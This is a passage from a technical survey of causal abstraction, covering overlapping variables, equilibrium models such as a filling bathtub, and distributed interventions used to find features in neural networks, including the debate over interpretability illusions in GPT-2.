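The faulty translation, by contrast, can occur without any overlap. In a high-level model with $Y_1$ as its only variable, setting $X_1$ to 0 leaves $Y_1$ free to be 0 or 1, depending on $X_3$, so ω again translates it as no intervention. But it turns $Y_1$ off whenever $X_1$ was the only input that was on. A modeller can fix this by changing ω so that a low-level intervention has no translation if it can alter a high-level variable without determining its value. With this stricter map, the model with only $Y_1$ works, but the model with both variables still fails because turning off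 $Y_1$ can turn off $Y_2$.

### What independent fixability detects

Woodward's *Downward Causation and Levels* uses independent fixability to test whether variables are distinct enough to be cause and effect. Every combination of their values must be possible, in a sense broader than "causally possible". A combination counts as impossible only if it conflicts with logic, mathematics, the meanings of the variables or certain structural facts about the system's possible states.

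In one of Woodward's examples, one variable is whether someone says hello and another is whether they say it loudly. Nobody can say hello loudly without saying hello, so the variables fail the test and neither can cause the other. A particle's position and momentum pass the test, even though momentum is mass times the rate at which position changes.

The pixel counts fail the test, because $U = 5{,}000$ and $L = 0$ cannot occur together. The energies pass, because a 1 kg object can have any kinetic energy $k$ and potential energy $p$, given a speed of $\sqrt{2k}$ and a height of $p/9.81$. By Beckers and Halpern's own rule, every high-level intervention on the energies therefore has a low-level counterpart, although they present the energies as a case in which some do not. The OR variables also pass. The test therefore detects the logical constraint between the pixel counts, but not the omitted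 mass or the faulty translation. Woodward excludes ambiguous manipulations by a separate requirement, which kinetic energy does not meet with respect to potential energy.

Two variables can also be distinct when one describes a part of what the other describes. Woodward's main example is the Hodgkin–Huxley model of the electrical signal in a neuron, in which the voltage across the cell membrane affects ion channels that are part of that membrane. Experimenters used a voltage clamp to hold the voltage at a chosen level whatever the channels did, and molecular interventions can alter the channels while the clamp holds the voltage. The voltage and the channels' conductances are therefore independently fixable. So the fact that an attention head is part of a layer, for example, does not prevent a variable about the layer from affecting a variable about the head.

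### The cost of each remedy

Beckers and Halpern repair the energy example by allowing only the empty intervention and interventions that set speed, height and mass together. Each of these joint interventions translates to setting both energies, and the models commute. But this shows little, because setting both energies replaces both high-level equations and leaves none to test. An experimenter can no longer test how changing one energy affects the other.

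Joint interventions are more useful if the model has later variables. If the object falls without air resistance, its energy on landing is $K + P$, which is 11.81 J for the undisturbed object in the table and for any other object with the same two energies. But the two energies don't determine the landing speed. The 1 kg object lands at 4.86 m/s, while a 2 kg object that starts at 1.41 m/s from a height of half a metre has the same two energies and lands at 3.44 m/s. For the grid, Beckers and Halpern similarly allow interventions that set all 7,500 pixels in the upper and left halves, which they think may make sense for a visual effect that depends on both counts.

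Another remedy is to forbid changes to the shared part. If the mass is always 1 kg, kinetic energy depends only on speed and potential energy only on height, and the high-level model is a constructive abstraction, but it covers only objects of that mass. The standard definition of an ideal intervention, which Dong (2022) sets out in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, gives this restriction some support. An ideal intervention on $X$ with respect to $Y$ must not affect $Y$ by any path that bypasses $X$. Changing the mass affects potential energy directly, so it is not an ideal intervention on kinetic energy with respect to potential energy. Dong notes that this definition assumes the variables have no logical or other non-causal relations to one another, so a modeller has to adjust it before including the energies and the mass in the same model.

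Dong also argues that whether an intervention is well defined depends on the effect of interest. If a brake stops the object without changing its height, it releases 4 J of heat whether a change in speed or a change in mass raised the kinetic energy to 4 J. There is therefore no reason to forbid changes of mass when the effect of interest is the heat released.

For the OR variables, Beckers and Halpern require every allowed intervention to set $X_3$ to 0. Then $Y_1$ equals $X_1$, $Y_2$ equals $X_2$, and the abstraction holds. But this requirement rules out the empty intervention, so the high-level model no longer describes the undisturbed system. In a neural network, such a model would explain the network's behavior only when one unit is switched off.

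A third remedy is to merge the variables. Beckers and Halpern get a strong abstraction by replacing the two pixel counts with a single count of the black pixels in the upper and left halves together. The merged count is 2,500 both when only the top-right quarter is black and when only the bottom-left quarter is black, so it is ambiguous for any later variable that depends only on the upper half.

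Merging does not help with the other two examples. Doubling the mass doubles the total energy, but ω still translates an intervention on the mass as no intervention. A single variable that records both $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ has the same problem when an experimenter sets $X_3$ to 0. The merged pixel count avoids this problem because fixing any pixel in the two halves rules out a count of either 0 or 7,500, so ω never translates fixing a pixel as no intervention.

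Variables that do not overlap are often a better choice. For the grid, an experimenter can set the quarter counts $A$, $B$ and $C$ freely, and they still determine $U$ and $L$. The only drawback is one extra variable. For the falling object, a modeller can divide both energies by the mass. The energies per kilogram, $\tfrac12 V^2$ and $9.81H$, have no low-level variable in common and together determine the landing speed. They do not determine the total energy, which still requires the mass. For the OR variables, separating the shared input brings back $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$, so the high-level model is no smaller than the low-level one.

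### Writing the constraints into the model

A modeller can also keep the overlapping variables and state how they are related. Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock (2023) do this in *Causal Models with Constraints* by adding constraints, defined by a set of permitted states, to a causal model. A solution must satisfy both the equations and the constraints, and some variables may have no equation. Beckers et al. describe their framework as in many ways formalizing suggestions in Woodward's (2011) *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*.

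The simplest example from Beckers and colleagues has one variable for a temperature in Celsius and another for the same temperature in Fahrenheit, with the usual conversion as a constraint. Outside conditions set the Celsius value to 35, and a patient suffers heatstroke at 40 or above. If the modeller sets the Fahrenheit value to 104, the model has no solution, because the Celsius equation still gives 35 while the constraint requires 40. The modeller first has to disconnect the Celsius variable from its equation, an operation written as $\mathrm{disc}$. The constraint then gives 40 degrees Celsius, and the patient has heatstroke.

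Disconnecting a variable specifies how an intervention takes place. For the object in the table, a combined model has equations for speed, height and mass, and constraints that define the two energies. Setting $K$ to 4 has no solution by itself, because the speed and mass still give 2. The result depends on what the modeller disconnects:

- $\mathrm{disc}(V),\ K \leftarrow 4$ raises the speed to 2.83 m/s and leaves $P$ at 9.81.
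- $\mathrm{disc}(M),\ K \leftarrow 4$ raises the mass to 2 kg and $P$ to 19.62.
- $\mathrm{disc}(V, M),\ K \leftarrow 4$ allows every speed and mass with $MV^2 = 8$, so $P$ can have any positive value.

Beckers and colleagues treat total cholesterol the same way. If the modeller disconnects only LDL, LDL accounts for the whole change in the total, but if the modeller disconnects every component, the manipulation is ambiguous.

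They also describe a point in a plane by both its Cartesian coordinates and its polar coordinates (distance from the origin and angle). For example, the point (3, 4) is 5 units from the origin. We can set its horizontal coordinate to 4 by sliding it sideways to (4, 4), moving it outwards at the same angle to (4, 5.33), or rotating it about the origin to (4, 3). Rotation can't set the coordinate to 6, because it keeps the point 5 units from the origin.

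The same approach handles the other two examples. Setting $U$ to 5,000 and $L$ to 0 has no solution, so the modeller doesn't need a separate list of forbidden combinations. Setting $X_3$ to 0 is itself an intervention, because $X_3$ is still in the model and needs no translation.

These models describe the overlap correctly but do not restore modularity, because no intervention can give $K$ a new value and leave the equations for both speed and mass unchanged. The combined model is also larger than the low-level model, since it contains the variables of both levels. Beckers and colleagues show how to turn any abstraction map into constraints of this kind, and they suggest treating disallowed interventions as having no solution. They add that a more systematic account of which interventions are meaningful would still be useful.

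## A filling bathtub described by its resting state

The averages, energies and pixel counts each summarise a system at one moment. A modeller can also summarise a process over time by recording only the values at which it settles. Each high-level variable then comes from the history of a single low-level variable, and no two share the same one, but modularity can still fail. The standard example is a bathtub with the tap running and the drain open. Iwasaki and Simon described it in 1994, and Blom, van Diepen and Mooij (2020) use it in *Conditional independences and causal relations implied by sets of equations* to work out which interventions a set of equations can describe.

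### The tub at rest

Let $I$ be the inflow, $D$ the depth of the water, $P$ the pressure at the drain and $O$ the outflow. Deeper water raises the pressure, and higher pressure speeds up the outflow:

$$P = gD, \qquad O = vP, \qquad \frac{dD}{dt} = I - O.$$

Here $g$ stands for gravity and $v$ for the size of the drain. With $I = 2$ and $g = v = 1$, the depth $D$ changes at the rate $2 - D$. It rises when below 2 and falls when above 2, so it settles at 2.

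At rest the depth no longer changes, and the last equation becomes $O = I$. A modeller who knows the inflow can now solve the equations one at a time:

$$O = I, \qquad P = O/v, \qquad D = P/g.$$

Simon's 1953 causal ordering algorithm finds the same order. Read as a high-level causal model, these equations make inflow the cause of outflow, outflow the cause of pressure, and pressure the cause of depth. But in the process itself, depth affects pressure and pressure affects outflow.

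The table compares the real tub with the high-level model under four changes, each starting from the tub at rest:

| Change | Real tub: outflow, pressure, depth | Resting-state model: outflow, pressure, depth |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the inflow to 4 | 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 4 |
| Double the size of the drain | 2, 1, 1 | 2, 1, 1 |
| Hold the depth at 3 | 3, 3, 3 | 2, 2, 3 |
| Pump water out at a rate of 3 | no resting state: the tub empties | 3, 3, 3 |

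The model correctly predicts the effects of changing the tap, the drain or gravity. Blom and colleagues point out that moving the tub to the Moon would change only the resting depth. The model fails when someone directly controls the depth or the outflow.

To hold the depth at 3, someone has to keep adding water at a rate of 1, because the drain removes 3 and the tap supplies only 2. The outflow no longer equals the inflow from the tap, so the equation $O = I$ fails. It held before only because the depth could rise or fall until the two were equal. In the high-level model, this is the equation for the outflow, so intervening on the depth has changed another variable's equation, which violates Woodward's second condition. Intervening and settling also don't commute. Holding the depth at 3 and then letting the tub settle gives a pressure of 3, while replacing the depth equation in the resting-state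 model gives 2.

Pumping produces a worse error. The depth falls steadily until the tub is empty, but the model predicts that it will rise to 3, so someone relying on the model to make the bath deeper would pump the water out.

### Which equation an intervention replaces

"Set the depth to 3" is an ambiguous manipulation here, and Mooij (2026), in *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models*, removes the ambiguity by changing the definition of a hard intervention. In his framework, an intervention specifies which equation it replaces as well as which variable it sets and to what value. The tub has three equations at rest, so there are three ways to set the depth to 3:

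- Replacing $O = I$ gives an outflow of 3 and a pressure of 3. This is what happens when someone adds water to hold the depth.
- Replacing $O = vP$ gives an outflow of 2 and a pressure of 3. Someone could achieve this by narrowing the drain to two thirds of its size.
- Replacing $P = gD$ gives an outflow of 2 and a pressure of 2. This would take gravity two thirds as strong.

The resting-state model uses $P = gD$ to compute the depth, so its prediction is correct only for the change in gravity. The equations are still modular, in the sense that each of these interventions replaces one equation and leaves the other two in force. The model fails because of how it assigns equations to variables.

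Mooij, Janzing and Schölkopf (2013), in *From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models*, avoid reassigning the equations by labeling each resting equation with the variable whose rate of change it came from. In the tub, $O = I$ then belongs to the depth. Holding the depth at 3 removes that equation and gives the correct pressure and outflow. Pumping water out at a rate of 3 requires both $O = 3$ and $O = I = 2$, so the model has no solution. This is also correct, because the tub then has no resting state. But under this labeling, the depth's equation doesn't contain depth, so it can't be used to compute it.

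### Dash's condition

Dash studied the general problem in a doctoral thesis, *Caveats for Causal Reasoning with Equilibrium Models* (2003), and in a later paper, *Restructuring Dynamic Causal Systems in Equilibrium* (2005). The thesis defines two operations on a causal model $M$. "Do" fixes some variables $U$ at values $u$ for all time, and "Equilibrate" replaces a changing variable $X$ by its resting value. The question is when the order of the two operations makes no difference:

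$$\mathrm{Equilibrate}\big(\mathrm{Do}(M, U = u),\, X\big) = \mathrm{Do}\big(\mathrm{Equilibrate}(M, X),\, U = u\big).$$

*Learning Why Things Change* (2012) attributes two conditions to Dash's work of 2003 and 2005. The positive condition is that a variable is self-regulating, meaning that it appears directly in the equation for its own rate of change (or for its highest derivative, if the model also includes accelerations). Dash proves that equilibrating such a variable commutes with manipulation. When the rate of change is zero, that equation can serve as the equation for the variable itself, so all the other variables keep their equations.

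The negative condition applies when a variable influences its own rate of change only through other variables in the model. Dash proves that commuting then fails if neither the dynamic model nor the resting-state model contains instantaneous cycles, because some arrow must reverse. In the tub, depth affects its own rate of change through pressure and outflow, and the arrow from depth to pressure reverses at rest. Dash also proves that, if stability requires feedback, such a model always contains variables whose manipulation leaves the system without a stable resting state, as happens with the pump.

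These two conditions do not cover every model. Dash conjectures that commuting fails whenever a variable is not self-regulating and its feedback passes through other variables in the model, but offers no proof.

A small change to the tub makes the depth self-regulating. Suppose water also seeps through the walls at a rate equal to the depth, so that

$$\frac{dD}{dt} = I - O - D.$$

At rest, the depth equals the inflow minus the outflow, $D = I - O$, and the tub settles with depth, pressure and outflow all equal to 1. The depth now has its own equation, and pressure and outflow keep theirs. Holding the depth at 3 gives a pressure and an outflow of 3 in both the real tub and the model. Using a pump to fix the outflow at 1.5 gives a depth of 0.5 in both.

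Leaving out variables can have the same effect. If the original model keeps only inflow and depth, substitution gives $dD/dt = I - vgD$, which does contain the depth. The resting equation is $D = I/(vg)$, and it can be replaced with $D = 3$ without error. Dash found this dependence on detail in a model of gas under a weighted piston. A model with only the weight, the temperature and the height of the piston gives the right answer when the height is fixed with pins. A model that also includes the pressure and the force on the piston gives the wrong answer, because it computes the pressure from the weight, but once the pins carry the load, the pressure depends on the temperature and the height. Researchers often add variables to make an explanation more accurate, but here the added variables make it lose modularity.

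More data from the resting system would not reveal the problem. Dash simulated a tub in which pressure adjusts fastest, outflow more slowly and depth slowest, and recorded 10,000 runs at each of 29 times. An algorithm that infers causal graphs from statistical dependence then recovered four graphs in turn as the time increased, though it recovered none of them between 20 and 750 steps. Pressure and outflow are self-regulating in this simulation, and the graphs in which only they had settled agreed with the process. The reversed order appeared between 1,000 and 2,000 steps, once the depth had settled too. The graph that fits the resting data therefore gives the wrong answer when someone holds the depth fixed.

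Weinberger (2021), in *Intervening and Letting Go*, disputes that such a graph is inadequate. He argues that some systems have two incompatible causal models, one for when someone fixes a variable and one for when they let it go, and that there is no basis for preferring either. This is a fair defence of the resting-state model for someone who only adjusts the tap or the drain. But the model is still not modular, because the equation for the outflow depends on whether anyone is holding the depth fixed.

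### Linear processes that always settle

Rubenstein and colleagues prove a positive result for a class of linear processes that move in discrete steps:

$$X_{t+1} = A X_t + E.$$

The matrix $A$ contains the influence of each variable on each other variable one step later, and $E$ is random noise that keeps the same value throughout a run. The allowed interventions hold any chosen variables at constant values at every step. The abstraction map τ takes the whole history to its limit. At rest, $X_{t+1}$ and $X_t$ are equal, so moving each variable's effect on itself to the left-hand side gives

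$$Y_i = \frac{\sum_{j \neq i} A_{ij} Y_j + E_i}{1 - A_{ii}}.$$

The high-level model with these equations is an exact transformation of the process if $A$ is a contraction, that is, if each step shrinks the distance between any two states by at least some fixed proportion.

The theorem depends mainly on the contraction assumption, which ensures that the process settles under every allowed intervention, because holding some variables constant can't push two states further apart. The assumption also keeps every $A_{ii}$ below 1, so the denominator is never zero and each variable can keep its own equation. This bound connects the theorem to Dash's condition, because the change in variable $i$ over one step contains the term $-(1 - A_{ii})X_i$, which makes every variable in a contraction self-regulating. Similarly, for differential equations, *Robustness of Model Predictions under Extension*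 (2020) matches each variable to its own resting equation whenever all the variables are self-regulating.

The original tub settles when nobody touches it, but it does not meet this assumption. In steps of 0.1 time units, with pressure and outflow each responding one step late, its depth follows

$$D_{t+1} = D_t + 0.1\,(I - O_t).$$

The depth's coefficient on itself is exactly 1, so the formula for its resting value would divide by zero. Checking that a process settles when left alone is therefore not enough to justify a causal model of its resting state.

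A contraction is sufficient but not necessary. In the same steps, if two states of the leaking tub differ by 1 in depth, then one step later they differ by 0.9 in depth and by 1 in pressure. They have moved further apart, but the tub's resting-state model is still modular. Rubenstein and colleagues note that the linear equations can also be replaced by more general ones, although the resting equations may then have no explicit formula.

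The restriction to lasting interventions also matters. Tipping a bucket of water into the original tub can raise the depth to 3 for a moment, but the depth then returns to 2. A model of the resting state can therefore represent an intervention as setting the depth to 3 only if the intervention holds the depth there at every step.

### Cycles and lost starting points

The leaking tub's resting-state model is modular but cyclic. Depth determines pressure, pressure determines outflow, and outflow determines depth. The step-by-step process has no such loop, because each variable affects the others only at later times. Removing the time index merges the copies of each variable at different times into one, so influences that ran forward in time form a loop. Rubenstein and colleagues use their theorem to interpret the equations of such cyclic models as describing where an acyclic process comes to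 rest. On this interpretation, the order of the equations need not match any order of events.

Geiger and colleagues observe that abstraction generally creates cycles, and give a sorting algorithm as an example. Bubble sort compares neighbouring entries in a list, swaps any pair in the wrong order and repeats until nothing changes. Each intermediate list depends only on earlier ones, so the low-level model is acyclic. Geiger and colleagues abstract it into a cyclic model whose solutions are the sorted lists. For a list with only two entries, the resting equations could be

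$$L = \min(L, R), \qquad R = \max(L, R).$$

Any pair with $L \leq R$ satisfies the resting equations. The algorithm turns (3, 1) into (1, 3), but (2, 7) also solves them. The equations guarantee that the list is sorted but don't determine which list it is, because that depends on the starting list.

A reversible chemical reaction has the same gap, and no choice of structural equations can fill it. Suppose that substance $A$ turns into $B$ and back again:

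$$\frac{dA}{dt} = B - A, \qquad \frac{dB}{dt} = A - B.$$

If the reaction starts with 10 units in total, it settles with 5 units each of $A$ and $B$. If someone holds $B$ at 8, $A$ settles at 8, so the structural equation for $A$ has to be $A = B$. By the same reasoning, the equation for $B$ has to be $B = A$. With no intervention, these two equations allow any pair of equal amounts, since they leave out the fact that $A + B = 10$. That fact can't replace either equation, because the total stays at 10 only while nobody adds or removes anything. If someone holds $B$ at 8, $A = 10 - B$ would wrongly give 2 units of $A$.

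In *Beyond Structural Causal Models* (2020), Blom, Bongers and Mooij show that structural causal models cannot give a complete causal account of dynamical systems at rest. They introduce a more general class, causal constraints models, which they construct from differential equations and initial conditions. For the reaction, such a model can include $A + B = 10$ as a constraint that applies only when nobody intervenes on either amount, unlike the conversion between Celsius and Fahrenheit, which holds under every intervention. Mooij considers causal constraints models more general than his own equation-based framework, which he presents as a compromise between flexibility and the ability to reason with causal graphs.

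## Features spread across several neurons

The energies and pixel counts lost modularity because they shared low-level parts. Features in a neural network share parts too, since one neuron often contributes to several features and one feature often depends on several neurons. This sharing doesn't break modularity if the features together keep all the information in the neurons, because an experimenter can then change one feature and hold the others fixed. But the experimenter has to change several neurons together to do this, since overwriting a single neuron often changes several features at once.

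### Two inputs rotated by 20 degrees

Geiger and colleagues give the example of a small network that computes whether two binary inputs are both 1. Its two hidden units hold the inputs rotated by 20°:

$$h_1 = 0.94\,x_1 + 0.34\,x_2, \qquad h_2 = -0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2.$$

Rotating back recovers the inputs, which are the network's two features:

$$f_1 = 0.94\,h_1 - 0.34\,h_2, \qquad f_2 = 0.34\,h_1 + 0.94\,h_2.$$

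The output is 1 if $f_1 + f_2 = 2$ and 0 otherwise.

Suppose an experimenter believes that $h_1$ carries the first input. To test this, they run the network on (1, 1) and overwrite $h_1$ with its value from the input (0, 1). If they are right, the first feature should fall to 0 and the second should stay at 1.

| | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $f_1$ | $f_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input (1, 1) | 1.28 | 0.60 | 1 | 1 |
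| Input (0, 1) | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0 | 1 |
| Input (1, 1), $h_1$ copied from (0, 1) | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.68 |
| Input (1, 1), $f_1$ copied from (0, 1) | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0 | 1 |

Instead, the first feature falls to 0.12 and the second to 0.68. Fixing $h_1$ at a value $c$ is a hard intervention on a neuron, but it changes the equations of both features. Without it, $f_1 = x_1$ and $f_2 = x_2$. With it,

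$$f_1 = 0.94\,c + 0.12\,x_1 - 0.32\,x_2, \qquad f_2 = 0.34\,c - 0.32\,x_1 + 0.88\,x_2,$$

so each feature now depends on both inputs. The last row of the table shows a clean intervention on the first feature, which has to change both neurons.

Interchange intervention accuracy partly hides the mistake because it compares only outputs. When $h_1$ is treated as the first input, the high-level model predicts the network's output correctly for 13 of the 16 combinations of base and source. In 12 of those 13, the prediction is 0, which the network outputs for almost any disturbed state. The high-level model predicts 1 for four combinations, and the network outputs 1 in only one of them, where base and source are both (1, 1). Copying $f_1$ instead of $h_1$ gives the predicted output in all 16.

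"Set the first feature to 0" is ambiguous unless the experimenter says what to hold fixed. Starting from the input (1, 1), changing only $h_1$ until $f_1$ reaches 0 lowers $f_2$ to 0.64, while changing only $h_2$ raises $f_2$ to 3.75. A distributed interchange intervention removes the ambiguity by holding the other feature coordinates fixed. The experimenter rotates the activations into feature coordinates, replaces the chosen coordinates with their values from the source input, and rotates back.

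### When interventions combine like hard interventions

Hard and soft interventions replace a neuron's equation outright, so they cannot isolate a quantity spread over several neurons. A distributed intervention keeps part of what each neuron would have computed. Geiger and colleagues therefore admit interventions that build the new equations out of the old ones. This class is too wide to be useful by itself, because it includes every possible way of turning one model into another with the same variables. They narrow it by requiring a set of interventions to combine in the way hard interventions do, and they call such a set an intervention algebra. It has two defining properties:

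- Interventions on different variables commute, so their order makes no difference.
- A later intervention on the same variable overrides an earlier one.

One of the paper's examples uses the digits of whole numbers. Starting from 472, setting the tens digit to 5 and the units digit to 9 gives 459 in either order. Setting the tens digit to 5 and then to 1 gives 412, because the second setting overrides the first. A single variable that holds a whole number therefore behaves like a collection of separate variables, one for each digit. Flipping a binary variable does not work this way, because a second flip undoes the first instead of overriding it.

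The rotated network has two such algebras, one for its neurons and one for its features, but the order of interventions can matter when one is on a neuron and the other is on a feature. For the input (1, 1), setting $h_1$ to 0.34 and then $f_1$ to 0 leaves the second feature at 0.68, but in the opposite order it stays at 1.

Geiger and colleagues prove that every one-to-one translation of a model's variables is an exact transformation. If $F$ computes all the variables from their causes and τ is the translation, the translated model's equations are

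$$F^*(v^*) = \tau\big(F(\tau^{-1}(v^*))\big).$$

The translated model updates its state by translating it back into the network's state, applying the network's original equations and translating the result forward again. A hard intervention on a translated variable corresponds to translating the network's state, overwriting that variable and translating back. In the proof, the translation τ and its inverse cancel, so the two models commute for every such intervention.

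The theorem does not depend on the particular network, so it cannot be used to identify good features. It holds for a rotation by 45° as well as for one by 20°. The guarantee also fails once a modeller discards information. Geiger and colleagues give an example in which $X$ is 0 or 1 and $Y = X + 2$. If the modeller merges the two values of $X$ into one, the high-level model no longer determines whether $Y$ is 2 or 3.

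Geiger and colleagues describe the two properties of an intervention algebra as a sense in which hard interventions are modular. Woodward's sense is different and concerns whether equations stay the same. Interventions on digits can be modular in the first sense but not in the second. Suppose a later variable is $Y = X + 5$, and a modeller who has seen only the inputs 40 to 44 proposes that the tens digit of $Y$ always equals the tens digit of $X$. With $X = 42$, $Y$ is 47 and the equation holds. Setting the units digit of $X$ to 7 changes $X$ to 47 and $Y$ to 52, so the tens digit of $Y$ is now 5 while that of $X$ is still 4. Intervening on the units digit of $X$ has broken the proposed equation for the tens digit of $Y$, although the digit interventions still commute and override one another as the algebra requires.

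The exact translation of $Y = X + 5$ into digits would have included the carry, and its equations would have held under interventions. A one-to-one translation thus lets each of its variables be fixed independently, and each intervention on them corresponds to a single low-level intervention. An experimenter still has to test whether a simpler set of equations for those variables is modular.

### Polysemantic neurons and modular features

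A polysemantic neuron helps represent several high-level concepts. Both hidden units in the rotated network are polysemantic, because each depends on both inputs. Geiger and colleagues define modular features as any set of variables produced by a one-to-one translation whose interventions form an intervention algebra. The features $f_1$ and $f_2$ qualify, as do the neurons themselves and whole attention heads. The definition is deliberately permissive, and Geiger and colleagues treat the usefulness of a particular set of features as a hypothesis that experiments can refute.

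The linear representation hypothesis is that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. If it is true, rotations are the only translations researchers need. Geiger and colleagues consider this too restrictive as a general assumption, and a simple case supports them.

Suppose a low-level model has two outside inputs, $a$ and $b$, a switch $P$, and two slots, $S_1$ and $S_2$. If $P$ is 0, $S_1$ holds $a$ and $S_2$ holds $b$, and if $P$ is 1, $S_1$ holds $b$ and $S_2$ holds $a$. The high-level model has two variables, $A = a$ and $B = b$, and τ uses $P$ to determine which slot holds which input. With $a = 7$ and $b = 4$, the slots contain (7, 4) or (4, 7), depending on $P$, but $A$ is 7 and $B$ is 4 in both cases.

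To set $A$ to 9, an experimenter can fix the switch at 0 and put 9 in $S_1$, or fix the switch at 1 and put 9 in $S_2$. Both methods leave $B$ at 4. Fixing only the switch correctly translates to no intervention, because the contents of the slots move with the switch, so $A$ and $B$ keep their values. Fixing only $S_1$ at 9 has no translation, because the 9 could be the value of either variable. Every high-level intervention therefore has a low-level counterpart, and the models commute for every low-level intervention that has a translation.

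This makes the high-level model a strong abstraction. But it is not constructive, because $A$ and $B$ both depend on the switch and both slots, so they have no separate groups of low-level variables. The case therefore counts against Beckers and Halpern's conjecture that every strong abstraction is constructive. The technical conditions they left unspecified might still exclude it, but the model is acyclic, and its only odd feature is that the location of a value varies.

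A one-to-one translation from $(P, S_1, S_2)$ to $(P, A, B)$ solves the problem, because $A$ and $B$ then each have their own low-level variable. But a rotation can't perform this translation, because $A = (1 - P)S_1 + P S_2$ involves multiplying one variable by another.

### Learning the rotation from interventions

In the 20° example the right rotation is known in advance. For trained networks, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search, which learns a rotation from the results of interventions. Earlier methods tried out groups of neurons one after another and assumed that different high-level variables use different neurons. In distributed alignment search, the researcher chooses a layer, a high-level model and a number of rotated dimensions for each high-level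 variable. Training then repeats three steps:

1. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and apply the current rotation to both sets of activations.
2. Copy the dimensions that belong to the chosen variable from source to base, rotate back and run the rest of the network.
3. Compare the output with the high-level model's prediction, and adjust the rotation by gradient descent to bring them closer.

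The network's weights and the high-level model stay fixed throughout, so training changes only the rotation.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues tried this on the hierarchical equality task. Unlike the hand-built network described earlier, theirs was a trained three-layer network that solved the task perfectly, with random vectors as the objects. They tested three high-level models. One is the earlier model, which computes whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. Another computes this only for the left pair, and the last merely stores the identity of the first object. With 16 neurons in each layer and eight rotated dimensions for each variable, the interchange intervention accuracies were as follows, where 0.50 is chance:

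| High-level variables | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality of both pairs | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Equality of the left pair | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

All three high-level models give the right answer on every ordinary input, so only interventions can distinguish them. For the model with both equalities, the best group of neurons in a brute-force search scored 0.60, and the neurons closest to the learned rotation scored 0.73. The network computes the two equalities in its first layer, but not in separate sets of neurons. These scores are the best of three runs and come from the data used to train the rotation, so they may be somewhat too high.

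Geiger, Wu and colleagues also tested the method on random networks, which had learned nothing. It could not raise the accuracy above chance on small networks, but it could on networks with hidden layers far larger than the 16-dimensional input. High accuracy is therefore weaker evidence when the method searches many dimensions.

A second experiment used BERT, a language model, trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. The two sentences differed in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". The high-level model had one variable for whether the first word implies the second and another for whether the sentences contain a negation. With 256 dimensions of layer 9 assigned to each variable, this model had an accuracy of 1.00. But a further rotation split the "implies" dimensions into one part for each word, with an accuracy of 0.98, so those dimensions recorded the two words rather than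 the relation between them. The same test on the equality network scored 0.51, so that network did have a separate variable for the relation. A perfect score thus shows that an experimenter can set the proposed variable as a unit, but not whether the variable has parts that can be set separately.

Later researchers loosened the method's requirements. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), a study of the language model Alpaca, presented Boundless DAS, which learns the number of dimensions for each variable during training. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) used rotations to look for variables that hold numbers, and scored them on interventions held out from training. The method can only test a high-level model already proposed, so *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) classes it as a "what-then-where" strategy. By November 2025, *Addressing divergent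 representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) described a more general version, in which any learnable invertible map can replace the rotation and a leftover subspace holds activity with no effect on behaviour.

### Directions that work through an inactive path

A learned direction can change the output as predicted even if the network does not normally use it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion and demonstrate it with a network that copies its input:

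$$(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x), \qquad o = 2h_2 + h_3.$$

The unit $h_1$ has no effect on the output, $h_2$ is 0 in every ordinary run, and $h_3$ appears to determine the output by itself. Suppose an experimenter patches along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$. This sets the sum $h_1 + h_2$ to its value on the source input and leaves the difference $h_1 - h_2$ unchanged. With a base of 1 and a source of 5, the sum becomes 5 and the difference stays at 1, so $h_1 = 3$ and $h_2 = 2$. The output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, as if the direction carried the input. But $h_3$ has not changed, and the effect comes entirely from the normally inactive $h_2$. If the experimenter instead copies both $h_1$ and $h_2$ in full from the source run, $h_2$ stays at 0 and the output stays at 1.

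Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, a language model. The task was to complete a sentence containing two names, one of them repeated, with the name that had appeared only once. For example, "Mary and John went to the shop, and John handed some milk to" should be followed by "Mary". Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on the position of the repeated name, and that heads in later layers use it to pick the other name. The feed-forward part of layer 8 seemed to contribute little. It has 3,072 activations but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space have no effect on its output.

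Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find one direction for name position in this feed-forward layer and another in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. They measured how much patching along each direction shrank the gap between the model's scores for the right name and the wrong one. A reduction above 100% means the wrong name scores higher on average.

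| What they patched | Reduction in the gap | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole feed-forward layer | −8% | 0% |
| Residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Every part of the residual stream connects to something later, so for the direction there, Makelov and colleagues removed the part that three of the later heads do not read. In the feed-forward layer, removing the part of the direction that cannot influence the output eliminates most of the direction's effect, and patching the whole layer does not reproduce that effect at all. Makelov and colleagues still found a direction, with an even stronger effect, after replacing the layer's weights with random ones, which is good evidence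 that the search can succeed in a layer that has learned nothing about name position.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, dispute both the evidence and the word "illusion". They read a rate of 4.2% as a failure to find anything, since their own study of Alpaca had reached about 85%. They also point out that the gap can halve without any change in behaviour, for example if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. This is possible but does not describe the GPT-2 result, where the right name starts out about 33 times as likely as the wrong one and is still about six times as likely after a typical gap is reduced by 46.7%. Makelov and colleagues add that three components with an effect of this size would be enough to flip the answer.

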